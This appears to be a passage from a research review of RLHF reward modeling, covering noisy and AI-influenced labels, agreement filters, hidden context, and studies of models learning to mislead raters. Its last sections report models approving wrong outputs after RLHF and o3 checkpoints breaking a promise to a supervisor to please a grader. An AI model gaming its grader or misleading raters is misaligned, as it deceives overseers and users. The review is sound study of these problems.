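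Many robustness tests cannot detect this problem because they simulate bad labels by flipping a fixed share at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) follows this protocol and describes it as standard. Real error rates vary by item. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, are noisy, and argues that noise is more common on complex or ambiguous prompts. *CleanRM* (2026) also treats the error rate as specific to each item and uses a small number of clean labels to correct for it. To protect the ranking, the error rate therefore has to be below one half on each kind of item, not just on average.

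### When raters share an assistant

The invented example of 100 items from the first section fails that condition, because raters who see the assistant's verdict are wrong 70% of the time on the 30 items the assistant gets wrong.

Suppose each item now stands for a recognisable type of question with many labels, and a model learns to give the majority label for each type. Like a very large panel of raters, the model gets all 100 types right if it learns from raters who worked alone, but only 70 if it learns from raters who saw the verdict. The second set of labels is slightly more accurate (72% against 70%), but a model trained on it learns to reproduce the assistant's verdicts.

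This result depends on whether the model can tell apart the types of question the assistant gets wrong. If the assistant were wrong on 30% of questions within every type, with no visible pattern, 72% of the labels for each type would still be right, and the model would learn the correct answer to all 100. An AI assistant's mistakes probably lie between these cases. For instance, it may often be wrong about recent events or tables with unusual layouts, and a reward model could learn to recognise both.

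### Keeping the labels that look reliable

Developers can try to remove bad labels before training, usually by looking at raters' confidence or agreement. This creates a possible route from overconfident raters to a bad reward model:

1. Some context makes raters more confident, or makes them agree more, without making their labels more accurate.
2. Developers use confidence or agreement to decide which labels to keep or how much weight to give them.
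3. Wrong labels made with such context are therefore more likely to survive, or count for more.
4. The reward model learns from those labels and repeats their errors.

Good evidence supports the first premise when the added context is an explanation or a suggested verdict. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, for example, explanations raised confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones.

There is less public evidence on the second, because companies rarely describe their filters in detail. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the pairs on which a rater had a strong preference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, describes collecting three labels per pair and discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement. Two raters out of three is 67%, so that rule keeps only unanimous pairs. Applied to the 100 items, with three raters on each, it gives these results:

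| | Raters alone | Raters who see the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of majority labels before filtering | 78.4% | 74.5% |
| Items with a unanimous label | 37 | 62 |
| Wrong labels among those items | 2.7 | 10.4 |
| Accuracy of unanimous labels | 92.7% | 83.3% |

The filter improves both datasets. It helps even when raters see the same verdict, because they agree less often on items where that verdict is wrong. But it lets through almost four times as many wrong labels from these raters as from raters working alone. A developer without gold labels would see only that assistance had raised the number of usable items from 37 to 62.

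For stated confidence, whether the third premise holds depends on how the labels are filtered. If everyone's confidence rises equally, more wrong labels pass a fixed cut-off, but a filter that keeps the most confident half still selects the same labels. That second filter also runs into trouble when only some of the labels were made with the context, because labels with inflated confidence then displace better ones.

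Dropping these signals altogether would discard information about the strength of a preference, which can help train a reward model. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested three measures of strength on MultiPref, the dataset with four labels per pair. Its method sorts comparisons by strength and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the stronger ones. With agreement among the four raters as the measure, the reward model scored 3.0 points higher than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench 2, a set of test comparisons, and matched the ordinary model's score with about 30% fewer pairs. Raters' own statements that a preference was "clear" or "slight" added only 0.6 points, which could be chance (p = 0.414). Response time performed poorly, perhaps because raters also had to fill in other questions.

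Other experiments support this. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), raters said which of two preferences was stronger, and most results got worse when the researchers scrambled those judgments. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports better RLHF results from reward models trained on a "robust" subset of preferences. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds in simulations that ambiguous labels lead to worse choices, and suggests filtering out those labels.

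The argument is therefore weaker for confidence than for agreement. Stated confidence added almost nothing in ResponseRank, so a developer loses little by ignoring it. Agreement is more useful, but showing raters the same AI verdict directly distorts it. Developers can avoid this by measuring agreement only among raters who have not seen the same AI output.

ResponseRank also offers a partial remedy for inflated confidence. It compares stated preference strengths only within one rater's labels, so a rater who calls every preference "clear" gains no extra influence. Developers could likewise compare strengths only among labels made with the same kind of context. This would cancel a rise in confidence that affects all labels equally, but not one that is larger for wrong labels.

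### Context that the reward model never receives

Accurate labels can still produce a flawed reward model if raters knew something that is missing from the model's input. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this missing information hidden context. It includes the rater's identity, the instructions they followed and anything they could observe that was not given to the model.

Suppose 70% of the users who ask "Is coffee good for you?" are healthy and need response A, while 30% have high blood pressure and need response B. Without information about the user, raters picture a healthy person 70% of the time and label accordingly, so their label suits the actual user 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If they have a note about the user's health, every label suits the user.

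In both cases, 70% of the labels favor A. A reward model that receives only the query and the two responses therefore gets the same training data and learns to prefer A either way. The note improved the labels by 42 percentage points but did not change the reward model.

That reward model also doesn't account for how much each group loses from getting the wrong answer. Suppose a healthy user loses 1 unit of benefit by getting B, while a user with high blood pressure loses 10 by getting A. The average loss is then 3 units if everyone gets A and 0.7 if everyone gets B, but A still wins most of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about grants for poorer students, so training on their preferences removes information that a minority badly needs.

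The obvious remedy is to put the context into the reward model's input. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, divide the model's error into two parts. Let Δ be the true gap between two responses, Δ̂ the predicted gap, c the true context and ĉ the context that the model assumes. Then:

|Δ(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

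The first term on the right is the error the model would make if it were given the correct context. The second is how much its prediction changes when it assumes the wrong context. For example, suppose a user has high blood pressure and the true gap between A and B is −2. The model predicts −1.5 with the correct context and +0.85 when it assumes the user is healthy. The total error is 2.85, of which 0.5 comes from imperfect judgment and 2.35 from the wrong assumption. More labels of the same kind would not reduce the 2.35.

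To test whether reward models use context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write prompts, each with two responses and two contexts. Which response is better depends on the context. For example, one prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. In one context the essay should cover nutritional and historical facts, and in the other it should cover the economic impact on the food industry. A reward model based on the small language model Mistral 7B picked the right response 51% of the time without the context, which is about chance, and 87% of the time with it. Further training on such examples raised the accuracy with context to 98.5%.

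These pairs were deliberately easy to judge once the context was known, so gains on real queries are likely to be smaller. On conversations from the website Chatbot Arena, adding a context that GPT-4 inferred from the prompt and responses raised the original Mistral model's accuracy only from 77.6% to 79.3%.

Reward models can also fail to use the context they receive. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to give poor responses higher ratings because the user wanted bad examples. A model that followed it would almost always give the lower score to the response people ordinarily prefer. The Mistral reward model still gave that response the higher score in 65% of the Chatbot Arena pairs, and in 52% after the extra training.

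Some hidden context stays the same across a rater's labels, as *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out, so a model can infer it from that person's other choices. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) does this by estimating a hidden variable for each rater. In an experiment by Pitis and colleagues with five invented users, a profile that GPT-4 Turbo inferred from 32 choices raised average accuracy from 53% to 76%, close to the 80% achieved with the true profile. These methods can't recover a note about one user's blood pressure, because the rater's other labels contain no information about it. The developer has to store the note and train on it, and after deployment the language model will need the same kind of information about its own users.

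### Reward models from labels made with tools

Evidence about whether a response is true is a different kind of hidden context. If a rater checks a response against a table of vitamin contents, the result is the same for every user, so the label stays valid when the table is removed. The reward model may still lack the fact needed to predict that label.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested how such labels affect a reward model. They started from one that averaged 71.0 points across several benchmarks, and had people label further preference pairs in three ways. The reward models trained on the additional labels scored as follows:

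| What raters had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also an AI-written description of the task, the desired qualities and guidelines for judging | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, including search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Under the full protocol, raters had to check facts with a search engine and test code by having an AI model run it. They could consult AI assistants but could not leave the decision to them. The assistants' judgment alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because in a related test, filtering pairs with only AI judges improved the score by just 0.1, though the raters may have used better AI models than those judges.

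The same people labeled a different set of pairs under each condition. Beforehand, Liu and colleagues had checked that reward models trained on the three sets scored within 0.6 points of one another. The written guidelines' benefit over the conversation alone, 0.7 points, is hardly larger than that difference. The full protocol's benefit is much larger, but raters may also have improved with practice, and the design does not separate the effects of search, code execution and AI advice.

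This seems to be the only published experiment that trains reward models on labels that people made with and without assistance. It reports neither the accuracy of the labels nor the raters' confidence, so the better reward models are indirect evidence of better labels. It also doesn't train a separate language model on each reward model. OpenAI's work on CriticGPT compared training data with and without descriptions of known bugs, but the code differed too.

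Liu and colleagues also used trained reward models to filter millions of existing pairs, keeping many of those whose labels matched the models' rankings. They then reversed the labels on pairs from the discarded pool and added them back, which raised their best model's benchmark average from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the discarded labels must therefore have been wrong, at least by the standards of the benchmarks. Comparing labels with a reward model's rankings can apparently identify bad ones when the model was trained on carefully checked labels. A reward model that had learned to favor confident answers would filter less well, because it would tend to keep the pairs that shared its bias.

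### Training against a reward model that lacked the facts

Wen and colleagues measured how people judged a language model's outputs before and after RLHF. For questions about long passages, they tried two reward models, a general one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages. For programming tasks, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, which imitated raters' own simple tests. People then judged outputs for 250 questions per task.

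| Measure | Passages, general reward | Passages, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of outputs approved | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate before RLHF | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Raters' error rate after RLHF | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after RLHF | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

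After RLHF, raters approved more outputs, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. On passages, raters labeled more wrong answers as correct with full confidence, while on programs the increase was mainly in wrong approvals at 75% confidence. Raters used the full three minutes per passage question and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so they were not putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained on the gold labels instead, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

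The training behind these results was not ordinary RLHF, although they became a common example of ordinary RLHF teaching models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the code. In the passage task, the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but never the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

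The language model lacked the facts too. The code cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the resulting models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then corrected the set-up with the general reward model by giving both models the full passage. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near chance (50%) in the original experiment. When they removed the passage information again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing passages therefore explain why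 the model failed to learn the task, but the slight decline in accuracy in the original experiment also depended on the older model or the other changes.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they corrected only one of the three set-ups. The task-specific reward model had the same flaw. The programming experiment had a milder one, because roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and nobody has rerun it with full descriptions. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, since real raters often can't check long texts either. But their paper did not mention the missing passages, and their human raters could read the passage.

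The increase in wrong approvals is still a valid measurement of how people judged those models, but it can't show how often normal RLHF has this effect. The passage experiments are better evidence of the damage hidden context can do, because a reward model without access to the facts can reward little except plausibility. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

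### Learning what the grader rewards

In all these cases, a language model could exploit a flawed reward without representing it, because responses that happened to score well became more common. A more capable model might instead work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Such a model behaves just like one that shares its developers' aims, except where the grader rewards something they didn't intend.

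Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a way to distinguish them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted tasks completed at all costs. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the models had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although using it was the way to finish the job.

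A copy of the late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned the grader wanted the task completed, and 9% of the time if it had learned the grader wanted honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The same trend appeared with harmless preferences about coding style. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, but their behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

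The graders in these experiments were programs that score code, not reward models fitted to human labels, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may behave differently on other tasks. If the tendency does carry over to rewards based on human judgment, a model could start from what it has read about people, including that they tend to believe a confident answer, instead of having to discover raters' weaknesses by trial and error.
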